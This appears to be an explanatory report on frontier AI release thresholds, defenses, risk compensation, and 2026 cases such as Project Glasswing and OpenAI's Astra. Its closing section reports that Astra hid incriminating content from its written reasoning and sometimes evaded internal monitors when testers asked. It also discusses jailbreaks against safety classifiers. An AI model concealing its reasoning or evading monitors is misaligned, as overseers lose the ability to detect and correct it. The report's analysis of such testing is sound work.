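# Raising AI release thresholds as defenses improve, and the objection from risk compensation

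## What is a release threshold, and what does it mean to raise one?

A release threshold is the level of dangerous capability above which a developer or regulator withholds an AI model, or releases it only under restrictions. These thresholds apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and cover a short list of dangerous things those models might help someone do. Every version of the list includes making a biological or chemical weapon, and most include breaking into well-defended computer systems.

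Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies. But companies still mostly write their own thresholds and judge whether their own models have crossed them. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private firms should not decide alone what is safe enough, and that governments, universities and civil society should help set the limits.

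### From test to decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then describes the capabilities that would make that harm a real prospect, using two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without a person. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems on its own, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given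 only the goal.

OpenAI then tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and supporting software available, since a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Most tests are automatic, but the company can add expert probing or laboratory studies. It treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds that the company has counted models as over a threshold simply because it could not rule this out.

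An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then compares the results with the threshold and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A model below High can be released without extra measures. A model at High can be released only once the company judges that its safeguards make the risk small enough, and a model at Critical needs such safeguards even during development.

All of these outcomes have now occurred. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and tied its release to stronger safeguards. A later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed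 more time to meet its safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was also revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came near the Critical level.

So a threshold seldom works as a flat ban. Crossing it changes the terms on which people get the model.

### Forms of release

Those terms range from narrow to wide. Under the narrowest, only the developer's own employees use the model. In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a few trusted outsiders, often people who defend computer networks, and may open it to others later. Public access through a website or a programming interface is wider, but the developer still runs the model on its own machines, so it can watch what users do, block some requests, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Some developers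 also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customers' own material.

The most open kind of release is open weights, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately, and train it to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall the copies.

A release threshold depends on how the model is released as well as on the model itself. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing the weights or allowing fine-tuning can call for a new assessment of a model the company has already cleared. If the weights will be published, its testers are supposed to try fine-tuning the model themselves. One developer can therefore have several release thresholds at once, such as a high one for trusted users and a much lower one for open weights.

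### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are capability thresholds, which are limits defined by what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a corresponding capability threshold for models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or a society will tolerate. For example, a risk threshold for cybercrime might allow a release only if it raised the chance of a given amount of economic damage by no more than a set number of percentage points.

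Older industries often work this way. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

When 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks, the text left them free to use capabilities, risk estimates or other measures. They have mostly used capabilities, though not always under that name. OpenAI, for instance, sorts models into "risk tiers", yet each tier describes what a model can do. (Regulators also use a cruder measure, the amount of computation that went into training. The European Union's line is 10^25 operations. It serves to pick out models for closer inspection, and it is a poor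 guide to whether any one of them is safe to release.)

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, since harm is what people want to limit. But risk is hard to estimate. A company can test a model now, but to estimate a risk it needs to know how often attackers would try, how often they would succeed and how bad the result would be. There is little data from past incidents, and the worst outcomes are rare. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on likely attackers and on where society is vulnerable. Because the estimates involve so much guesswork, a company that wants to release a model can easily understate the risk.

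Capability is easier to measure, but it is only a proxy. The same model does more harm when there are more able and willing attackers, or when hospitals run old software. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is. They argue that this can make thresholds too strict, because other factors, such as society ramping up its defenses, may prevent the harm.

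OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures the help a model gives an attacker against a fixed baseline, the tools that existed in 2021, but doesn't include how fast a country could detect an outbreak or produce a vaccine. OpenAI mentions defenses only as background, where one of its reasons for worrying about the Critical level is that society would have few protections against a new agent of that kind.

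Koessler and colleagues recommend that a developer or regulator first decide how much risk is tolerable, then trace the paths by which a model could lead to harm, and then ask how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit. That capability becomes the day-to-day threshold. They want this exercise to inform the choice of threshold, not dictate it, at least until risk estimates improve.

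If defenses improve while the tolerable risk is unchanged, the same exercise yields a higher capability threshold. A developer can therefore, in principle, raise a capability threshold without accepting more harm, whereas raising a risk threshold always means accepting more.

### Societal defenses and safeguards

Defenses here are distinct from safeguards, which are the protections that a developer builds into or around its own model. In biology, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen exchanges between the user and the model and block help with weapons. Some trusted users are exempt. For cyber misuse, OpenAI can rely on monitoring that catches malicious users before they do harm on an unacceptable scale.

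Societal defenses lie outside the model and the company that develops it. A firm that makes DNA to order can screen orders and refuse to ship the sequence of a dangerous virus. A hospital or a power company can patch known flaws in its software before somebody exploits them.

Safeguards and patches fail in different ways. A safeguard covers only one company's model. It fails if a user finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the restrictions) or a thief steals the weights, and it mostly stops working if the developer publishes them. An installed patch closes the hole to every attacker, whatever model they use. But the developer controls its safeguards and can test them before release, whereas it cannot install patches on other people's systems and may have only a rough idea of how many people have installed them.

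Both companies mention helping to improve societal defenses, which is a weaker commitment than making release depend on those defenses. Anthropic promises to write recommendations for policymakers on detecting and responding early to novel biological and chemical threats. OpenAI lists pandemic preparedness and tools for cyberdefense among the things it should contribute to as its models reach the relevant thresholds.

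### Four reasons for raising a threshold

Raising a release threshold lets developers release more capable models, even though "raising the bar" usually means making a standard harder to meet. A developer might raise its threshold because societal defenses or its own safeguards have improved, because a rival has already released something similar, or because the old threshold was always too low. These justifications have little in common, though an outsider may see the same decision in each case.

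Improved safeguards are the reason already built into company policy. In April 2025, OpenAI's rule was to halt development of a model at the Critical cyber level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Seventeen months later, it had such a model and a set of safeguards to support releasing it. The case for release rested on the company's ability to control its own product, and would have been much the same if no one else's software had become safer.

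A rival's release supports a different argument, that the danger already exists and one more model adds little to it. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. This loosens the safeguards without changing the capability threshold, but the effect is again that a dangerous model is released under less strict conditions. Williams and Freund describe a similar escape clause in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead each company to act recklessly because it expects the others to.

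Clear cases of a threshold that was simply too low are harder to find. The closest is Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy. The old policy had two thresholds for models that automate AI research, one at the work of an entry-level researcher and one at a dramatic acceleration of the whole field. The new policy kept only a version of the higher one. But Anthropic justified the revision as a whole by citing competition and the bad incentives the old rules created, so it isn't a clear case of correcting a mistake.

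That leaves improved societal defenses, which the rest of this report discusses. Suppose every DNA manufacturer began to screen its orders. A model that could talk a novice through making a virus would then be less dangerous, because the novice would have more trouble getting the material. Some writers on AI policy conclude that developers should be free to release models they would previously have withheld.

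The main objection comes from the study of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. For example, a cyclist might put on a helmet and then ride faster downhill. Economists have argued over how common such behavior is since Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules.

A developer that releases a more dangerous model because the world has become better defended does something similar, but deliberately and as a matter of policy. If screening halves the expected harm from a given model, and developers respond by releasing one that is twice as dangerous, the public is no safer than it was before the screening. It does have a more useful model, which may be worth something. A smaller increase in danger would use up only part of the safety gain, and a larger one would leave the public less safe than it was without the screening.

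## Why let the threshold rise as defenses improve?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from one kind of attack as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage when it does. A more capable model can raise any of these numbers, and better defenses can lower any of them.

The main argument for letting the threshold rise is that a fixed capability threshold becomes stricter in effect as defenses improve, without anyone deciding that it should. The threshold is based only on what the model can do. If every DNA manufacturer starts to screen its orders, a model at the threshold does less harm than the company was prepared to accept when it set the limit, and the public goes without models that would have met the original standard of risk.

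### How defenses reduce harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" to mean changes in society that reduce the harm from AI without changing what AI can do or who has it. The paper divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing fake emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's computers, and sells its weapon designs to a foreign state.

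A release threshold acts on the spread of the capability. Adaptation acts on the stages after that:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could keep its employees' contact details private, and the state could punish offenders.
- Defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer could train its staff to spot fake emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files.
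- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The manufacturer could plant misleading documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust the stolen designs.

Roughly speaking, avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defense lowers the success rate and remedy lowers the damage.

How much a defense is worth depends on which attacks it stops. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. About $50 billion of that would come from common, low-skill crime such as phishing. If defenders' own AI tools stopped 75% of the low-skill part, the total would fall to about $31 billion. If they stopped all of it, $18 billion would remain from more skilled attackers, still far above the paper's $1 billion benchmark for unacceptable harm. Most of the inputs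 were chosen for illustration, so the dollar amounts are not reliable estimates. But the calculation shows how even a huge improvement in everyday security could be too little to justify releasing a model.

Biology has a similar problem. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker can obtain a pathogen in several ways, such as ordering DNA, taking a sample from a laboratory collection or isolating it from the environment. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Perfect screening of DNA orders would close one route and lower that chance to 19%, which removes less than a third of the risk at this stage.

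### Who proposes a moving threshold

Few writers have turned this reasoning into a rule. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) do so most explicitly in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They ask developers to consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, and what a skilled team could make it do after further training. These factors determine society's exposure to harm. Societal resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, determines how much exposure is acceptable. A release crosses the threshold when exposure outpaces resilience, so a model that is too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable later, when society is better prepared. They also suggest that thresholds for open models may be "adjusted upward"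 over time as outside developers find and report threats together.

Z.AI has a commercial interest in rules that permit open weights, but the framework is not especially permissive. It sets lower capability thresholds for open weights than for models that stay on the developer's machines, because releasing weights gives every kind of user access at once, including professional teams that can remove the safeguards and republish the model. However, it gives no numbers. Tse and colleagues want developers to make an overall judgment, so a developer eager to release a model could interpret "resilience" in whatever way justified the release.

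Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses an economic model to reach a related position. Commey calls a capability threshold a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models can warrant different release policies if defenders are quicker to use one of them, or attackers can already get something like it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects capability thresholds to change as society's infrastructure adapts to AI, but does not commit to whether they will rise or fall. Under the method that Koessler and colleagues recommend, better defenses lead to a higher threshold if the tolerable risk stays the same.

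Bernardi and colleagues come close to proposing a rising threshold, but they don't say how much adaptation would justify which release. They argue that adaptation can enable open development, because without it the main way to prevent unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict openness. A well-adapted society, in their view, could have more of the benefits with less of the harm. The other arguments for a rising threshold come mostly from writers who don't propose one, but who hold that withholding models has drawbacks and works only for a while.

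### What withholding costs

A limit that grows stricter by accident may improve safety, but Bernardi and colleagues think restrictions also do considerable harm because they are blunt. A developer that removes a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and the scientists who study disease.

Keeping the weights private has other drawbacks. Tse and colleagues note that some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights, which a website or programming interface doesn't provide. An organization that can't let sensitive data leave its premises can run an open model locally. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can train an open model further for their own use. Open weights also let people outside a few rich firms and countries build on AI.

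The harm to defenders matters most here, since a rule meant to protect people could leave them less protected. Commey models whom a restriction delays. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. The volunteers who maintain widely used software often have none of these options.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, a sophisticated attacker waits about 1.05 years on average for an adequate substitute, and a defender about 1.43 years. Commey assumes each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding one, so the probability of still lacking one after *t* years is e^(−*t*/average wait). After one year, this probability is 39% for the attacker and 50% for the defender. If the AI model is equally useful to both, releasing it immediately therefore adds more to defenders' capabilities than to sophisticated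 attackers'.

The result reverses if defenders have the shorter wait. With average waits of five years for attackers and eight months for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders. Opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the whole capability.

Commey ran the full model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with removable safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. When Commey widened the ranges, controlled access came out best in 32% of combinations. The argument that withholding hurts defenders therefore holds for only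 some AI models, and someone has to measure the waiting times to know which.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue from history in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, but later gave up. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time in the early internet, so openness caused some harm even in the field where it worked best. Software is also a favorable case for their argument, because a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it.

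### Why withholding is temporary

Training a model to recognize images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to two trends. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for that accuracy about every nine months. Together, those rates imply a 160-fold fall in cost over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

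As time passes, more people can afford any given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the same money also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. The richest developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others will reproduce it later. Pilz and colleagues call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious users the critical period, and say governments should use it to build defenses. The leading developers can help with their stronger models, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

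This may not work everywhere. Even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of capabilities that favor attackers so heavily. They also warn developers against publishing weights too readily, since publication ends the critical period at once. Their paper therefore supports building defenses but gives little support to early release.

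Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, applies the same economics to policy. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Controlling the frontier is feasible for a while because few organizations can afford to build frontier models. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, and one that required a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

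Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Society can use this time to help power and water companies secure their systems, stockpile protective equipment, or develop drugs that work against many viruses. In her view, developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping frontier models private for some months or years, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts sooner.

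She is not confident this will be enough. AI may advance too fast, or someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already available much better at hacking. Her argument also applies only to misuse by people, and she is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

Experts disagree about how long the buffer lasts. Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, but conclude that a government determined to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities would need ever more intrusive powers, such as requiring licenses for new models, and that a single breakthrough in cheap training could still undo the effort. Resilience, by contrast, spreads the defense over many places and works wherever the attack comes from.

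How much a long head start helps depends on how quickly defenders and attackers act. In Commey's model, giving selected defenders early access works only if they deploy protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take about five months on average to deploy protections and attackers take about a year to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, the same head start succeeds 11% of the time, and lengthening it barely helps.

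This argument conflicts in part with a threshold tied to defenses. Toner supports a short delay followed by wider access, but she doesn't propose withholding access until defenses are ready. Suppose the buffer runs out while hospitals are still using unpatched software. A threshold tied to defenses would require the developer to keep withholding its model, but that achieves little if similar models are already widely available. The spread of capabilities explains why society will eventually need defenses, but by itself it supports release after a set time, whether or not those defenses are ready.

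### An estimate of deaths from open weights

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a LessWrong post written soon afterward, includes a guess that publishing the weights of models with that ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them private with good safeguards.

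Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. The author puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase closer to 0.3 points, or some allowance for deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many moderately competent people want to start a pandemic. A few well-publicized attacks might also inspire others, as mass shootings do.

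At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, but still thinks the total benefits probably exceed the costs. The author is much more worried about AI systems taking over from humans, which they consider roughly 30% likely, and thinks open weights help reduce that risk. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies study and modify capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

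A small reduction in takeover risk can outweigh 100,000 deaths. That number is about 0.001% of the world's population, so lowering the chance of human extinction by about 0.001 percentage points would balance a year of those deaths. The argument then depends on whether open weights lower that chance at all. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models. The author calls the release of such models a "large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and does not campaign for it, but thinks that people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against it.

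Better defenses would change the estimate. The author thinks that much stricter screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from models that can contribute substantially to advanced weapons research. Screening might therefore justify releasing the first kind of model but not the second.

### The constant-risk rule

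The simplest way to tie a threshold to defenses is a constant-risk rule, which raises the threshold just enough to keep expected harm the same as defenses improve. Suppose capability comes in steps, and each step doubles the harm a model would do in an undefended society. The public tolerates 8 units of harm, so the threshold begins at step 3. Then new defenses stop 75% of the harm at every step.

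| Capability step | Harm before defenses | Harm after defenses stop 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 |

Under the constant-risk rule, the threshold moves to step 5, where harm is again 8 units. In general, if defenses stop a share *d* of the harm, the threshold can rise by log₂(1/(1 − *d*)) steps. It can rise one step if defenses stop half the harm, two if they stop 75%, and three if they stop 87.5%.

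Had the threshold stayed at step 3, harm would have fallen by 6 units, to 2. Raising the threshold gives up that entire reduction to allow the release of more capable models. Economists who study risk compensation use the term "offset" for the share of a safety gain lost to riskier behavior. Here the offset is 100% by design.

Letting the threshold rise until risk returns to its old level can be reasonable. Suppose each step of capability is worth as much to the public as avoiding 5 units of harm. Before the defenses, step 3 added 4 units of harm and was worth it, but step 4 would have added 8 and was not. After the defenses, step 4 adds 2 units, step 5 adds 4 and step 6 would add 8. Weighing harms against benefits therefore puts the threshold at step 5, the same step as the constant-risk rule. But this depends on each new step being as valuable as the last. If the fifth step is worth only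 3 units, the threshold should stop at step 4, and harm should fall from 8 to 4.

Whether to hold harm at 8 units also depends on where that figure came from. If the public weighed the benefits and accepted 8 units of harm in return, holding harm there respects its decision. But if 8 was merely the lowest level anyone could reach without giving up AI models altogether, nobody ever judged it acceptable, and the new defenses are a chance to lower it.

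A release may benefit different people from the ones it puts at risk. This is a particular problem for open weights, because Tse and colleagues tie the threshold to the resilience of "the receiving society", and a published model goes to every society. Suppose half of the people exposed to the model live in countries with the new defenses and half live in countries without them. At step 5, the well-defended half suffers 4 units of harm and the other half 16. The total is 20, above the 8 that the rule was supposed to maintain. A threshold for open weights therefore has to reflect the defenses in place everywhere the model can do harm.

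The example also assumes that defenses stop the same share of harm at every step, which is probably not true of DNA screening. If they stop 75% at step 3 but only 50% at step 5, harm at step 5 is 16 units, twice the tolerated level. Harm can also exceed the tolerated level if the developer overestimates the defenses. There is little evidence so far of how well they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

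Some advocates of resilience would reject the trade. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper about open-weight models, argues that resilience must advance alongside the models' capabilities but should reinforce AI governance, not replace it. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while its capabilities and their spread stay fixed. A constant-risk rule lets more capable models spread as soon as the harm falls, so the benefit goes to the users of those models instead of the people the defenses protect.

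Anyone who raises a threshold because defenses improved must also be willing to lower it when they weaken. A government might stop funding disease surveillance, or attackers might find a way around DNA screening. If the share of harm that defenses stop falls from 75% to 50%, harm at step 5 doubles to 16 units, and the constant-risk rule requires the threshold to return to step 4. Lowering the threshold works if the developer can still withdraw the model. With open weights, it would block only later releases, and the harm from existing copies of the step 5 model would stay at 16 units. Under a constant-risk rule, a developer should therefore publish weights only if it expects the defenses to hold for as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

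## Have AI developers tied wider release to better defenses?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built models that could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. Both companies gave these models to defenders first and released a restricted version to the public later, which resembles what a constant-risk rule might produce. But neither company announced that it would wait for outside defenses to reach a particular level. They gave weak security elsewhere as the reason for defenders' access, and cited their own safeguards when they justified the public release.

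### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a "head start". The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

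The partners would search their own code for flaws and fix them. Meanwhile, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reported flaws to the maintainers. A fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, so a few dozen organizations could in principle make a very large number of people safer.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 partner organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but those requirements don't measure how exposed the rest of society is.

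In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. It gave this as a reason to help defenders quickly, not as a reason to give everyone access to Mythos Preview.

### How much the defenders fixed

Anthropic reported on May 22 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders know little about how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, but Anthropic withheld most other details because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic promised to publish more once the patches were in wide use.

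The open-source figures are more complete. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as rated. By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. By convention, maintainers get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and that time had not run out. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, users of a new Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public.

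The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving them the details.

By September, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, had independently counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 2,736. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those, or 0.8% of all claimed findings. Because the total includes thousands of findings that nobody has reviewed, a fairer comparison is with the 2,298 that the ledger marked as either reported to a maintainer or fixed, of which about 9% had been fixed.

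Even this number is uncertain, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, about twice as many as its ledger, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest.

Epoch AI, a research organization, counted the serious flaws published by notable organizations across the industry. The count was about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that organizations are finding and disclosing far more flaws. But the count doesn't measure how many hospitals or water companies have installed the fixes, and the expected harm depends on that.

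These figures also show how hard it would be to write a release condition based on patching. Suppose Anthropic had promised to release the model once maintainers had fixed 80% of the serious flaws reported to them. In May, the share was 14%. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. Reporting them all at once would have cut the share to about 6% without making anyone's software less safe. A developer eager to release its model could also raise the share by reporting fewer flaws.

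### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Requests that the classifiers flag go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Mythos 5 does not have the cyber safeguards.

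Anthropic gave better safeguards as its reason for the public release. When it announced the two models, it said it had earlier hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to all users once it could reliably prevent misuse, and that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". It cited the Glasswing partners' work as an example of the good such models can do, but did not claim that this work had made the release safer.

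One week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the necessary safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic attributed the change to improvements over the previous few months but did not identify what was decisive in that last week.

The evidence for the safeguards was considerable but incomplete. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which paid them for finding weaknesses, but produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request). The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it could catch them. It also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so it could release the model sooner.

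Fable 5 came out 63 days after Project Glasswing began. Under the 90-day convention, a maintainer who learned of a flaw on the first day could still have been on schedule without having fixed it. An unfixed flaw matters mainly if somebody gets around the classifiers, which otherwise stop an ordinary user from getting the model to find or exploit it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the safeguards fail and that failure would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5 units. If patching halves the damage that attackers could do, the expected harm falls to 2.5 units with the same safeguards. The state of outside defenses is therefore relevant even to a release that relies on classifiers. Anthropic had some information about those defenses but did not present it as part of the decision.

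SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that US officials soon had their own doubts about the classifiers, fearing that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

The split between the two versions continued with the 5.1 update. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 became generally available in September, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

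### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak program

OpenAI followed a similar course. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By September 1 it had concluded that it had. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file.

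OpenAI justified releasing Astra anyway by saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky and added monitors that can stop a task in progress.

That is a real improvement, but 8.5% of the requests in those tests still got past the refusals, and the other layers have to catch them. One of those layers, monitoring, may have weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than its predecessor, and that it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. This matters mainly for harm the model might do on its own initiative, and Astra was otherwise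 less likely to break security rules. Still, the case for release depended entirely on protections that OpenAI controls, and the company did not claim that society had become better able to cope if those protections failed.

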